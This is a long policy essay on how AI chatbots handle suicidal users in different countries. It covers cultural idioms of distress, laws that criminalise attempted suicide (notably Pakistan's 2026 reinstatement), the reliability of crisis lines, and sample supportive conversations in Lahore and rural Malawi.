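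The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences of judgement. The imitation of one peer-support worker recommended referring the user to other help for 7% of prompts, and the imitation of another for 49%. All six practitioners worked in Singapore, so a provider that wanted its model to respond "the Singaporean way" would have to decide which of them to follow.

The benchmark is better at exposing that problem than at showing which system is safest. Thirty cases is a small sample for learning anyone's judgement, and two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten prompts and found that the rewriting had changed how serious the situation sounded in about 10% of them. Most prompts express ordinary stress or distress rather than suicidal thoughts, and each test stops after a single reply. The overall scores also combine Singaporean expressions with generic ones, so they can't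 show whether the systems missed more of the Singaporean ones.

All five systems nearly always offered sympathy when a policy called for it. They were less reliable at asking questions, which the local experts had particularly recommended for unclear messages. A model that sympathises without asking may sound culturally sensitive without finding out what the person meant.

### Stereotyping a person by country

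A model that adapts to "Pakistani culture" has to guess that a particular user shares it, and that guess can be poor. Nearly half of the South Asian patients in the Canadian trial were born in Canada, and about half spoke English as their first language. They included Muslims, Sikhs, Hindus, Christians and atheists. A model that brought up Islam and family honour with all of them would have been wrong about most. Even in Lahore, a user may be Christian, or may have turned to a chatbot because she is tired of being told how a good daughter should behave.

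Averages from treatment studies don't solve this. Arundell and colleagues acknowledge that grouping people by ethnicity has serious limitations, because both individual and group identity are complex. Hall and colleagues tried to record how far participants had taken on the culture around them, which might show who benefits from adaptation, but too few studies had collected it. A chatbot also has less chance than a therapist to correct a wrong assumption, because it can't see the user's face and may never learn why the user stopped replying.

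The objection is strongest against adaptation triggered by location, such as a hidden instruction to mention religion to anyone in Pakistan. It is weaker against teaching a model what "sinking heart" can mean, because the model applies that knowledge only after the user says the words.

### Norms that harm the user

Some cultural norms add to the danger. Clinicians in Pakistan report that a family's fear of gossip and concern for its honour, or *izzat*, are a major barrier to seeking help, as Husain and colleagues note in the adult trial. A model that deferred to *izzat* might advise a suicidal woman to keep quiet for her family's sake. Deferring would be even worse where people see suicide as an honourable response to disgrace.

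Supporters of adaptation can reply that understanding a norm doesn't require agreeing with it, and good adaptations often challenge one. The adult therapy in Pakistan trained patients to assert themselves and handle conflict in ways that suited their families. In Nepal, people may see trauma as a sign of bad karma and therefore as the sufferer's own fault. *Still Standing Inside* describes how using local idioms there alongside a Western explanation of trauma reduced the unintended stigma. The Albanian app tried to weaken the belief that suffering comes from God or fate and must be endured.

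It's hard to draw the line in that last example, because believing that suffering is fated might keep someone from seeking help but might also help them bear a loss that nobody can undo. A company shouldn't try to change a user's beliefs merely because its staff don't share them, but it can refuse to let the model support a norm that puts the user in danger. The common rules already set part of that limit by forbidding the model to present suicide as a solution in any culture. The model can't tell from the norm alone whether a particular family or faith is protecting someone or endangering them.

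### Asking instead of assuming

A model can avoid many of these mistakes by asking. Suppose the woman in Lahore writes about her sinking heart and her children. The model could say that this sounds very heavy to carry, and ask whether she has pain in her chest or a feeling more like dread. If she has chest pain, she needs urgent medical help. She answers that it isn't pain, and that it comes at night, after arguments with her mother-in-law. The model then asks, "When you say the children would be happier at your sister's, are you having thoughts of ending your life?" She writes, "Sometimes. Nobody here can know." The model thanks her for telling it, then asks whether she is in danger tonight and whether there is anyone, at home or elsewhere, she would feel safe talking to.

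Nothing in that exchange depends on her country or religion. If she had been a tired nurse in Montreal whose sister had a bigger garden, the same questions would have revealed that.

But asking can't replace cultural knowledge, because the right question depended on recognising that "my heart sinks" might be significant. Some people will also say no to a direct question because they are ashamed, and a long series of questions can feel like an interrogation. A provider still has to collect idioms from local clinicians and from people who have been suicidal, and update them as slang changes. It should match these idioms to the user's words rather than location, so that a Punjabi speaker in Montreal gets the same careful question as one in Lahore.

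## Whether seeking help puts the user in legal danger

When the woman in Lahore tells the model that nobody can know, she may be afraid of the police as well as her relatives. Under most policies, the model would suggest an ambulance or a hospital, but where attempting suicide is a crime, taking that advice could lead to an arrest. The law is fairly easy to look up, but how hospitals and police officers act on it matters more to her and is much harder to find out.

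### Where an attempt is a crime

Nobody has an exact count of the countries that punish attempted suicide. According to IASP, WHO put the number at 23 or more in 2023. Mishara and Weisstub's 2016 review found 25 countries with specific penalties, and ten more where people may face punishment under Sharia law. The largest figure, 52, comes from the crisis-line network LifeLine International. *Country Progress*, a tracker on suicide-decrim.network linked to LifeLine's campaign, lists 25 of the 52 as countries where attempting suicide is a crime and 27 as countries where the law is unclear. About 1.2 billion people live in these 52 countries.

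The counts differ because their compilers worked at different times and used different definitions. Mishara and Weisstub counted before six countries repealed the offence, so their 25 countries are probably not the same as the tracker's 25. How a compiler classifies a single country can also change a count from 23 to 24. Kenya, for example, still has the offence in its penal code, although a court has declared it unconstitutional. A provider's own table of laws needs an "unclear" value, because the model can't honestly tell users in those 27 countries whether an attempt is a crime.

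In most countries that criminalise attempts, the maximum penalty is one to three years in prison, a fine or both. Survivors can also get a criminal record, and in some places a court can set aside the will of someone who died by suicide. The table shows the position in countries where the law has changed or may soon change.

| Country | Is attempting suicide a crime? | Maximum penalty | Latest change |
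|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Yes | One year in prison; some states also allow a fine | Repeal bills before parliament, late 2026 |
| Kenya | Still in the penal code, but unconstitutional | Two years in prison | High Court ruling, January 2025 |
| Pakistan | Disputed while an appeal is pending | One year in prison, a fine or both | Court ruling, May 2026 |
| Jordan | Yes, in public places | Six months in prison and a fine | New offence, May 2022 |
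| India | No, with one narrow exception | One year in prison, under the exception | New criminal code, 2024 |
| Ghana | No | None | Repeal, 2023 |
| Malaysia | No | None | Repeal, 2023 |
| Guyana | No | None | Repeal, 2022 |
| Singapore | No | None | Repeal, 2020 |

### Colonial codes and recent repeals

Many of these laws descend from the Indian Penal Code of 1860, which Britain used as a model for its colonies in Asia, Africa and the Caribbean. Most of the colonies kept the offence after independence, while Britain abolished its own in 1961. Campaigners for repeal often cite this history, which helps them in countries where nobody has defended the law for decades. It is less persuasive where people support the offence for reasons of their own. Jordan's legislators created the offence in 2022, and Pakistani judges restored an 1860 provision on Islamic grounds.

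The countries that repealed the offence of attempted suicide replaced it with different measures. Singapore's police moved from enforcement to crisis support. Malaysia gave crisis officers the power to take a person into care instead of custody. Guyana made repeal part of a wider Suicide Prevention Act, which also set up a national commission.

In India, a 2017 law required the authorities to presume that anyone who attempts suicide is under severe stress, and the new criminal code of 2024 dropped the general offence of attempting suicide. The code still punishes an attempt meant to put pressure on a public official. Old cases also continue. Chishti (2026) reports in *Statutory Presumption Of Severe Stress Unrebutted* that a man accused under the earlier law had to wait until October 2026 for the Punjab and Haryana High Court to end the proceedings against him.

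In Kenya, the High Court struck down the offence of attempted suicide, agreeing with a petition that the national human rights commission and the country's psychiatrists helped bring that it violated the rights to equality, dignity and health. IASP's *The Decriminalisation of Suicide in Kenya* reports that a committee of the National Assembly has recommended repeal, but the bill still needs a third reading, the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Until then, IASP warns, police and health staff can still see the offence in the penal code and may keep enforcing it. A truthful answer to the user in Nairobi would therefore be that the High Court has struck down the offence, but an officer might still make an arrest.

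Nigeria's parliament is considering two bills to repeal the offence of attempted suicide. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Senator Asuquo Ekpenyong, who sponsored the first, pointed out that the country's mental health act treats a suicide attempt as a psychiatric emergency, while its criminal codes treat it as an offence. Most senators backed his bill at its second reading on 13 October 2026. Senate President Godswill Akpabio opposed it, arguing that survivors should still face prison.

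President Bola Tinubu then sent his own bill to the House of Representatives (ChapiOdekina, 2026, *Tinubu transmits bill to Reps to decriminalise attempted suicide*) and to the Senate, where Akpabio read out the covering letter on 17 November. Elijah (2026) reports in *Nigeria* that Akpabio welcomed this bill and said he had not meant to include people with mental illness. Neither bill had become law by then. The Senate's majority leader has also questioned how far a federal change would apply in every state, so users in Lagos and Kano might need different answers even after repeal.

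### Pakistan's reversal and the appeal

In December 2022, Pakistan repealed Section 325 of its penal code, which made attempted suicide a crime. Three lawyers challenged the repeal in the Federal Shariat Court, which can strike down laws it finds contrary to Islam. According to Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026), they argued that Islam forbids suicide, that the penalty deters people, and that repeal had in effect created a "right to suicide". The federal government replied that parliament had removed a punishment without approving of suicide, and that punishing people in distress goes against Islamic principles of mercy.

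On 18 May 2026 the judges sided with the lawyers. They held that suicide is a cardinal sin and an act against life, and that an attempt promotes such an act. They also rejected parliament's reason for the repeal, that people attempt suicide only because they are mentally ill. According to The Express Tribune's *FSC strikes down suicide law amendment*, the judges said that some people who attempt suicide are of sound mind, and that the repeal let them go free too. They argued that a criminal law is meant for the general public and can protect people with mental illness through exceptions, which Pakistani procedure already contained. They suggested that the government could spare people with mental illness from stigma by enforcing its mental health legislation. They also feared that without the offence nobody could prosecute those who urge children or other vulnerable people to die.

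The Council of Islamic Ideology, an official body that advises on whether laws accord with Islam, endorsed the judgment as an important step towards protecting human life (The News, *CII backs suicide attempt penalty, supports cornea donation and plastic ban*, 2026). Supporters of the ruling and suicide prevention workers therefore both want to protect life, but they disagree about whether punishment helps.

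The judges were right that parliament had overstated its case. IASP cites an Indian study in which 93% of people who had attempted suicide were psychiatrically unwell at the time, so some were not. But the case for repeal doesn't depend on all of them being ill. A man of sound mind who tries to end his life because of a debt needs help with the debt, and a year in prison would probably make the debt worse. Parliament could also create a separate offence of abetment, as Singapore does, to deal with people who encourage suicide.

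In *Criminalising suicide* (Dawn, 2026), a barrister objected that the judgment cites no suicide data or medical evidence. That is a good objection to the claim that punishment deters people, which evidence could support or undermine. It doesn't answer the religious argument, because statistics can't settle what Islam forbids.

The Pakistan Psychiatric Society has appealed to the Shariat Appellate Bench of the Supreme Court. It argues that the offence discourages vulnerable people from seeking medical help, according to IANS's *Pakistani court restoring criminal penalties for attempted suicide sparks concerns* (2026). The appeal was still pending when IASP last updated its account, in August 2026 or later.

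It isn't certain that Section 325 is in force in the meantime. The judges declared that their ruling took effect at once, but under Article 203D of *The Constitution of Pakistan*, a ruling of this kind doesn't take effect until the time for an appeal has run out or any appeal is over. The federal government had six months to appeal, so on that wording the offence could not have returned before mid-November 2026. A valid appeal would delay it further. Article 203F gives the right of appeal to parties in the original case, so any further delay may depend on whether the psychiatrists count as a party.

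Such a delay could once last for decades. Daily Times reports that the government's appeals against a ruling on the electoral system, filed in 1989, were still pending before the same bench 36 years later. Since an amendment in October 2024, the bench has had twelve months to decide an appeal, after which the ruling takes effect unless the Supreme Court suspends it. This may not help someone in a Lahore emergency ward, because a police officer there is more likely to have seen the headlines than to have read Article 203D.

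### Whether the threat of punishment prevents suicide

If the threat of prison deters people from suicide, a chatbot that reassures them about the law could do harm. Akpabio made a similar argument in Nigeria's Senate, warning that removing the penalty might encourage suicide.

Two studies from 2022 compared countries to test whether criminalising suicide deters it. IASP, which campaigns for repeal, summarises both. Lew and colleagues matched 20 countries that criminalise attempted suicide with 20 that don't, and compared their age-adjusted suicide rates from 2000 to 2019. They found no substantial evidence that the criminalising countries had consistently lower rates. Wu and colleagues compared 171 countries and found higher rates where the law penalised suicide. The pattern was strongest among women in non-Muslim countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines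 income, education and life expectancy.

Comparisons like these can't show that the law caused the difference. Countries that kept a colonial penal code may also be poorer or have fewer doctors, and matching removes only the differences researchers know about and can measure. National averages can't show whether the people who died knew about the law or feared it. Where the police rarely enforce the offence, which IASP says is common, a study may be measuring the effect of a law that few people have heard of.

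Poor data is a further problem. Families hide suicides where the law punishes attempts, and doctors may record them as accidents. This underreporting makes suicide rates in criminalising countries look lower than they are, so it can't explain why Wu and colleagues found higher rates there. But WHO's modelled estimates add further errors. For Pakistan, The News' *Criminalising suicide* (2026) quotes estimates of 7.5 suicides per 100,000 people in 2012, 2.9 in 2016 and 5.64 in 2021. Attempting suicide was a crime there in all three years. Estimates that vary this much while the law stays the same are unlikely to show the effect of changing it.

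Comparing a country with itself before and after repeal avoids some of these problems. IASP lists studies from Ireland, Sri Lanka, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden, none of which found a rise in suicide. India's national rate didn't rise after its 2017 reform either, although less developed states, with weaker services, had higher rates. In Ireland, deaths of undetermined cause fell after repeal, probably because officials became more willing to record suicides as suicides.

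That finding means recorded suicides can rise after repeal without more people dying. Campaigners can also use it to excuse any bad result. A fairer test would add together suicides, undetermined deaths and the kinds of accident that sometimes conceal a suicide, since relabelling deaths wouldn't change the total.

IASP repeats a report that suicide deaths in Singapore fell by 45% in the nine months after repeal took effect in January 2020, but the figure is probably wrong. Samaritans of Singapore, a suicide prevention charity, reported 400 suicides in 2019 and 452 in 2020. At the 2019 rate, there would be about 300 deaths in nine months, and a 45% fall would reduce that to 165. Roughly 290 people would then have had to die in the last three months of 2020, almost three times the usual number. The 45% may come from incomplete early records or may be a measure of something else. Even if it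 were right, it would be hard to credit the law, because those months included the start of the pandemic.

The threat of prison may also fail to deter people in a crisis, because many act within minutes of deciding to and have little time to think about prosecution. Lew and colleagues worried that fear of prosecution might lead some people to choose more lethal methods, but nobody has tested this directly.

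The evidence is good enough to reject the confident claim that criminalisation saves lives, but too weak to show how many deaths it causes. The first point matters more for an AI provider, because it means the provider has no good reason to think that a model removes a protective deterrent by calming a user's fear of the law or helping her reach a hospital despite it.

### How asking for help could lead to the police

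If a suicidal person confides in a chatbot, the police could find out from a hospital or ambulance service, from a relative or friend whom the chatbot's provider alerts, or through an official demand for the conversation.

The legal danger is best documented at hospitals. During Pakistan's campaign for repeal, many psychiatrists said that hospitals had to involve the police when a patient arrived after a suicide attempt, which The News reported could waste time needed to save the patient's life. According to IASP, campaigns in Ghana, Kenya and other countries collected accounts of police at hospital bedsides and of people held in custody while still unwell. In the Nigerian debate, Dayo Faduyile, a senator and doctor, said that some survivors had later died by suicide in detention.

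These accounts are believable, but they are second-hand, name no patients and give no numbers. IASP argues that evidence is scarce because people who could be prosecuted can't speak safely. That is probably true, but without more evidence we don't know how large the danger is.

Some people reach care in spite of the law. Husain and colleagues published the results of their adult trial in Pakistan in 2023, after a year of follow-up, so nearly all of the patients must have sought help while attempting suicide was still a crime. The trial can't show how many others didn't seek help, or how many of the patients dealt with the police.

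Notifying a third party could indirectly lead to police involvement. For example, a woman's brother might receive an alert and call an ambulance, and the hospital might then report her to the police. A hostile relative could also threaten to report her to control her.

The notice itself could cause trouble later if she tells the hospital that her injury was an accident, because the message on her brother's phone would show that she had discussed suicide. This risk follows from how such features work, but that doesn't show how often anyone comes to harm. The notice could also do the most good before an attempt, when she has committed no offence and her brother could still prevent the attempt.

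Conversations with chatbots can become evidence too. For example, American prosecutors cited ChatGPT conversations in their case against a man charged with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. A prosecution for attempted suicide could depend on whether the person meant to die, and a conversation from the night before might be evidence of that.

Police in Lahore would find it hard to get the conversation from an American company. The company could insist on a formal request through the American courts, which would have little reason to help prosecute something that isn't a crime in the United States. A company with staff and servers in Pakistan would be easier to compel. But an officer at the hospital might not need the company, because the conversation may be on the patient's phone or one she shares with her family. A provider can reduce that danger by making conversations easy to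 lock or delete, which would also help someone hiding from a violent husband.

OpenAI has said that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, which removes the most direct way for a chatbot to cause an arrest. But a user who follows the model's advice to go to a hospital may meet the police there and could still be arrested.

### What the model could tell the woman in Lahore

Suppose the woman has not harmed herself but is thinking about ending her life, and she asks whether a doctor would have her arrested. The most useful fact is that Section 325 punishes an attempt. Having suicidal thoughts isn't an offence, and neither is telling a doctor about them. If the model says so plainly, it may remove the fear that is keeping her from a clinic.

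The model should be more careful about the rest. If she asks about attempts, it can tell her that a court ruling in May 2026 made them a crime again, that psychiatrists have appealed, and that the law is uncertain for now. It can't promise that a particular doctor will keep everything confidential. If she has attempted suicide, the model could suggest that she ask a clinic how it handles this information before giving her name. She could then seek help without first revealing something that could be used against her.

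Now suppose she writes that she has already done something to end her life. The model should first tell her that she needs treatment immediately. It can give the number for Punjab's emergency ambulance service, Rescue 1122, tell her to go to the nearest emergency department if that would be quicker, and ask whether someone can stay with her. It should also urge her to tell the doctors exactly what happened. This advice may be as important as the phone number, because the right treatment may depend on what she tells them, and IASP notes that fear of arrest affects whether people describe an injury honestly.

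The hardest question is whether the model should also warn her, unasked, that the police may come. One argument for a warning is honesty, since she is about to act on the model's advice and most people would want to know about a risk of arrest first. A warning would also give her time to find a lawyer or ask a relative to come with her. If the police come and the model hasn't warned her, she may conclude that it tricked her, and next time she may tell nobody. The people who face this risk live mostly in poorer countries, so a company that keeps quiet about it also avoids an awkward subject by leaving them unprepared.

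The case against a warning is that she might die because of it. She may already be looking for a reason not to seek treatment, and the model would be giving her one. Without treatment she could die within hours, whereas Section 325 carries at most a year in prison, and police in many countries rarely enforce such laws. The warning might also be inaccurate, because it is unclear whether the offence is in force. In her current state, she is badly placed to weigh a small legal risk against a large medical one.

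During an emergency, there is more reason to leave out a warning. Doctors leave many things unsaid until a patient is out of danger, and few patients later feel deceived. But leaving something out is different from lying, and if she asks whether the police will come, the model should answer. It might say, "They may. The most a court could give you is a year in prison or a fine, and a lawyer can help you with that later. Right now you need a doctor, and I want you to go." It should never say that the hospital will keep the matter private or that she has nothing to fear.

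The same approach would work in other countries, though the facts would differ. The model could tell a user in Montreal that attempting suicide is not a crime in Canada. In Malawi, where campaigners are still working to repeal the law against it, the answer would have to be closer to the one for Lahore. When nobody is in immediate danger, the model can bring up the law without being asked if the user seems to be avoiding care because of it, since she has time to ask questions and choose where to go.

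### What evidence would settle it

Whether a chatbot should warn people that a hospital may report them to the police depends on how often hospitals do this and how many people the warning would keep away. Nobody has either number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning kept 2% of people who needed emergency treatment at home, and that one in ten of those died. For every 1,000 such people warned, two who might have lived would die. If the police came for 50 of the 1,000, few people would think that preparing nearly all of those 50 was worth two deaths. The answer would be less obvious if the police came for 800 and beat or jailed many of them.

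Police stations in Pakistan open a file, called a first information report, for each serious offence they investigate. Researchers could count the reports opened under Section 325 before the 2022 repeal and since May 2026, then compare the total with the number of patients whom hospitals in the same districts treated after a suicide attempt. Interviews with emergency doctors would show how often the police come without opening a file. A provider could fund such a study in its larger markets at little cost, provided the researchers left out patients' names.

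The second number is harder to get, because nobody could ethically withhold or add a warning at random in a real emergency. Researchers could ask people who have survived an attempt, and are now safe and supported, to read different versions of a chatbot's reply and say what they would have done. People don't always predict their own behaviour accurately, but large differences between the versions would still be informative. Pakistan's changes in the law are another test. If many people avoid hospitals because they fear prosecution, more should have come for treatment after December 2022 and fewer after May 2026, especially in cities where newspapers covered the ruling.

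A decision from the Shariat Appellate Bench would settle whether the offence exists, but the model would still need information on how often the police come when someone seeks hospital treatment. If researchers found that the police seldom come, the model could tell frightened users so, which would be more persuasive than general reassurance. If they found that the police usually come, the provider would need to look for hospitals that treat patients without reporting them, and direct users to one when it is close enough to reach in time.

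## What a referral is worth where services are scarce

Advice to go to a hospital helps only if the user can get to one, and a phone number helps only if somebody picks up. A model can usually assume both in Montreal but neither in a rural district of Malawi, so the same reply may do much less good there.

### Staff, money and clinics

Every few years, WHO sends health ministries a questionnaire on their mental health services. WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025) covers the 144 countries that answered the latest one. The table gives the median for each World Bank income group, except in the last column. Malawi is a low-income country, Pakistan is lower-middle-income and Canada is high-income.

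| Income group | Specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people | Psychiatrists per 100,000 people | Government spending on mental health per person | Countries with a suicide prevention programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | $0.04 | 0% |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | $0.34 | 36% |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 1.7 | $2.35 | 49% |
| High | 67.2 | 7.0 | $65.89 | 73% |

At these rates, a low-income country of 22 million people, roughly the population of Malawi, would have about 240 mental health specialists in total, while a high-income country of the same size would have nearly 15,000.

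The spending figure for the poorest group is uncertain because only eight low-income countries reported one. The staff figures leave out nurses and clinical officers in general clinics, the health workers a suicidal person in rural Malawi is most likely to meet. But few of them have learned what to do. Only 28% of low-income countries told WHO that they train non-specialist health workers in suicide prevention, compared with 79% of high-income countries.

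### How many countries have a crisis line

Nobody seems to keep a count of countries with a national suicide line open to everyone. The nearest figure comes from LifeLine International's *Crisis Helplines and Digital Crisis Support*, a joint statement by four helpline networks. It reports crisis helplines in 145 countries, within reach of about 7.1 billion people. IASP's *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now* says the directory Find A Helpline has verified services in more than 150 countries. These totals can include a country whose only helpline is for children or for victims of domestic violence.

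LifeLine International's *Fact Sheet October 2023* (2023) estimated that nearly half a billion people lived in countries that had no free, round-the-clock support and also treated suicide as a crime.

A "yes" in such a count can mean little, as it does in Malawi. suicide-decrim.network's *Malawi* profile lists crisis lines as available, relying on Find Helpline. Find A Helpline's *Helplines in Malawi* has five entries. Four are for gender-based violence, children, young people and drug problems, although some take calls on other topics. The fifth, Lifeline Malawi, offers general support by phone. The directory describes none of them as a suicide line, and a search for help with suicidal thoughts in the city of Zomba finds no local service.

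Lifeline Malawi is small. Malawi24 (2024) reported that in March 2024 the organisation gave smartphones to ten trained volunteers in Blantyre to respond to people in crisis, and that it planned to train ten counsellors across three districts. Others evidently see a gap, since allAfrica's *UK-Based Lady Launches Mental Health Foundation in Malawi* (2025) describes a new charity that hopes to set up its own crisis helpline.

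### Whether anyone picks up

Published tests of whether crisis lines answer are rare, and the best-known ones come from Indian journalists. For *How Are Suicide Prevention Helplines' Volunteers Trained*, FactChecker's reporters called KIRAN, a government mental health line that was supposed to run day and night, more than 40 times from ten states and territories. They reached a person three times. They also called eight lines run by charities, and all eight answered, as Scroll reported. At 10 pm on a Sunday, ThePrint called five lines advertised as open around the clock, and one answered.

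A few dozen calls by reporters can't establish an answer rate, but they show that an official, correct phone number can be nearly useless. Hours matter too, because suicide risk is highest at night. *Why India needs 24/7 suicide helplines*, by the Suicide Prevention India Foundation, counted about 50 helplines in the country, nine of which ran all day and night. *Suicide in Bangladesh* reports that the country's main suicide prevention line has operated for more than ten years but still isn't open around the clock.

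India's newer government service, Tele-MANAS, opened in October 2022 and was designed to fix several of these faults. A caller dials one free number and is connected to a counsellor in their own state. SPIF's *India Mental Health Helplines* lists 53 centres covering every state and territory, with counselling in 20 languages at all hours and a link to district psychiatric services for severe cases. Officials had reported more than two million calls by the middle of 2025. That count leaves out people who hung up before anyone answered, so it can't be compared with the KIRAN test.

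Much of the unreliability comes from a lack of money. Vaghela, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the global landscape of suicide helpline service*, surveyed 446 suicide helplines in 105 countries. Almost 80% said they had too little funding, and 56% had faced budget cuts since the pandemic. An AI provider that sends more people to these lines without helping to fund them may make callers wait longer. OpenAI's 2025 figures implied that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred of them rang a crisis line, the lines would get 12,000 more calls a week.

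### What crisis lines achieve

People who get through usually feel better by the end of the call. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress afterwards. Most of the studies were North American, but one came from Taiwan and one from Lebanon. The largest American study of suicidal callers, by Madelyn Gould and colleagues in 2007, assessed 1,085 people during their calls and reached 380 of them again some weeks later. Their intent to die had fallen by the end of the call, and their hopelessness had eased further by the follow-up.

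These studies mostly compare callers before and after the call, without a comparison group of people who didn't call. Some callers would have calmed down anyway, since the worst of a crisis often passes within hours. Callers who felt let down may also have been less willing to take a researcher's call.

The evidence on deaths is old and contradictory. In 1968 Christopher Bagley compared English towns that had a branch of the Samaritans, a listening charity, with similar towns that didn't, and found that suicide had fallen in the Samaritan towns. Ten years later, Jennings and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-matched towns, and the difference disappeared. A randomized trial would be unethical because it would leave some suicidal people with no one to call.

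Little of this research comes from places like Malawi. According to *Whose Narrative Counts* (Duman, 2026), about 85% of suicide research papers come from high-income countries. A system that worked through an American crisis line's partner hospitals may do less for a caller whose nearest hospital is a day's travel away. Recommending a crisis line that answers is still reasonable, because a calmer hour is worth having and the call carries little risk, but a provider shouldn't assume the referral has prevented a death.

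### Staying in touch after an attempt

The most hopeful result for countries with few specialists comes from a WHO trial that Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues published in 2008. The trial enrolled 1,867 people whom emergency staff had treated after a suicide attempt, in hospitals in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Half received the hospital's usual care. The other half also had a one-hour session about suicidal behaviour and where to find help, followed by nine phone calls or visits over 18 months.

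By the end of the study, 18 people in the usual-care group had died by suicide, compared with two in the group that staff had kept in touch with (2.2% and 0.2% of those the researchers could trace). Keeping in touch, which needs a phone and a trained nurse, prevented about one death for every 50 people contacted.

In a later analysis of the same trial, José Bertolote and colleagues reported in 2010 that 7.6% of the people in the contact group had attempted suicide again, compared with 7.5% of the others. It is hard to see how the calls could have prevented nine deaths in ten while preventing no attempts. People in the contact group may have reached hospital sooner or made less dangerous attempts. Or chance may have exaggerated a smaller benefit, since there were only 20 deaths in all.

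Later trials haven't repeated the success. A trial of the same programme with 200 people in French Polynesia found no fall in repeated suicidal behaviour, though it was much too small to detect an effect on deaths. In 2015 Allison Milner and colleagues combined the results of trials of phone calls, letters and postcards after self-harm. They found no clear drop in the share of people who harmed themselves again, but those who did had fewer repeat episodes. Regular contact is cheap and promising, but the evidence that it greatly reduces deaths comes from one trial.

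The result can't be applied directly to chatbots, because the staff in the WHO trial had met their patients and phoned them when they had promised to, while most chatbots wait for the user to write. But the trial suggests that a provider should look beyond the moment of crisis, and that "talk to me again tomorrow morning" might be worth testing as carefully as the helpline banner.

### India's reform without matching services

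India removed one obstacle to care but left others in place. Its 2017 law required authorities to presume severe stress in anyone who attempted suicide, and made the government responsible for giving that person care. Few districts had the staff to provide it. A national survey in 2015 and 2016 had found that 70% to 92% of people with a mental disorder, depending on the disorder, were getting no treatment. Tele-MANAS didn't open until five years after parliament passed the law.

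Suicide didn't rise nationally after the reform, but less developed states had higher rates, which IASP attributes to a lack of investment in mental health services there. The study can't prove that explanation. It covers 2001 to 2020, but the law took effect in May 2018, so it includes only about two and a half years under the law, and the pandemic disrupted the last of them. Some states may also have become more willing than others to record suicides as suicides.

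Still, the explanation makes sense. Ending prosecution makes it safer to ask for help, but that does little for someone whose district has nobody to ask. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it reassures a user about the law and then sends him to a clinic where no one is trained to see him.

### A referral as a chain

A referral to a crisis line works only if a suitable service is open, the user can reach it and is willing to call, and somebody answers in a language they share. The chance that the referral succeeds is the product of the probabilities of these conditions, each calculated only among users for whom the earlier ones hold.

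| Step | Montreal | Rural Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable line is open at that hour | 100% | 50% |
| The user has a phone, signal, credit and privacy | 95% | 60% |
| Somebody answers | 90% | 50% |
| They share a language | 95% | 90% |
| The user is willing to call | 30% | 30% |
| **The user talks to someone** | **24%** | **4%** |

The first Montreal figure reflects Canada's 988 service, which is open 24 hours a day. The other figures are guesses that show how the arithmetic works. None of the Malawian figures is disastrous on its own, but the user in Montreal is six times as likely to end up talking to someone, even though both users are equally willing to call.

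One bad step can make a referral almost useless in any country. If the Montreal line answered only three calls in 40, as KIRAN did, the 24% would fall to 2%.

The table also shows that persuasion helps little where few calls get through. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that few people use a helpline that a website merely displays, so providers want their models to recommend it more convincingly. If a better conversation doubled willingness to call to 60%, another 24 of every 100 users in Montreal would get through, but only four more in Malawi. The number in Malawi who decided to call and reached nobody would rise from 26 to 52, and some of them would take the silence as proof that no one cares. Where a line is unreliable, the model should say so before the user dials and have an alternative ready.

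### When no line answers in rural Malawi

The person in rural Malawi who wrote "I can't go on and nobody here can know" might be a tobacco farmer with debts he can't pay. Men accounted for 332 of the 366 suicides that Malawi recorded in 2023, according to Malawi24. His battery is low and he is paying for data, so the model should send short messages with the most important information first.

The model first asks whether he is thinking of ending his life and whether he has done anything to harm himself today. If he has harmed himself, he needs to get to the nearest hospital or health centre at once. He says he hasn't, but he has thought about ending his life every night this week.

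The model should next ask whether he has thought of using anything at home. This is the start of means restriction, which makes a method of suicide harder to reach. In farming areas the usual concern is pesticides, which accounted for about one in seven suicides worldwide, according to a 2017 estimate. The model shouldn't ask which product he has or what he imagined doing, because it doesn't need to know. It can suggest that he leave the pesticides with a neighbour or at a farm shop today. He can say he is worried about the children getting at them, so he doesn't have to tell anyone about his own thoughts.

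Putting a little distance between people and the means of suicide can save lives because people often act within ten minutes of deciding to, according to research that IASP cites. The best evidence on pesticides comes from Sri Lanka, where the suicide rate fell by about 70% in the two decades after 1995 as the government banned the most dangerous products. Locking pesticides up at home did much less. Melissa Pearson and colleagues gave lockable containers to farming households in 90 Sri Lankan villages and, after three years, found no clear difference in pesticide self-harm between those villages and 90 that got none.

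The farmer would hold the key to his own pesticide box, which is a good reason for the model to suggest storing the pesticide at a neighbour's house instead. But no one has tested whether this advice works when it comes from a chatbot, and a pesticide ban would protect far more people. Only 18% of the countries that answered WHO train pesticide regulators in suicide prevention, and none of the 29 African countries that answered do.

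Then the model can give him the number for Lifeline Malawi and tell him, "This line may not answer at night. If it doesn't, it isn't because of you. You can come back here and we'll work out the next step." He calls the line and nobody answers.

He could also try Chipatala Cha Pa Foni, Malawi's free national line for general health advice. Health workers answer it, as African Arguments' *I did it all on a phone* describes. It isn't a crisis service, but someone on the line might be able to tell him which clinic is open tomorrow and whether anyone at that clinic deals with mental health.

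Government clinics in Malawi don't charge for basic care, but he may dread what people will think. Seed Global Health's *World Mental Health Day 2025* (2025) reports that many Malawians have seen mental illness as spiritual weakness or witchcraft, and that some go to traditional healers first. The model can help him prepare what to say to the nurse. He could start by saying he hasn't slept for a week, which explains the visit to anyone who overhears, and add in private that he has been thinking about dying. He should know that attempting suicide is an offence in Malawi, but he can truthfully say he hasn't made an attempt.

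While they wait for morning, they can write a safety plan. The model asks what the bad nights have in common, and he says they follow visits from the man he owes money to. It asks what has got him through so far, where he could go to be around other people, and whether there is anyone he could bear to tell. A good plan uses his answers, in Chichewa or Tumbuka if he prefers, and fits on a scrap of paper, because his phone may be dead when he needs it. He can leave out the heading so that anyone who finds the paper won't know what it is.

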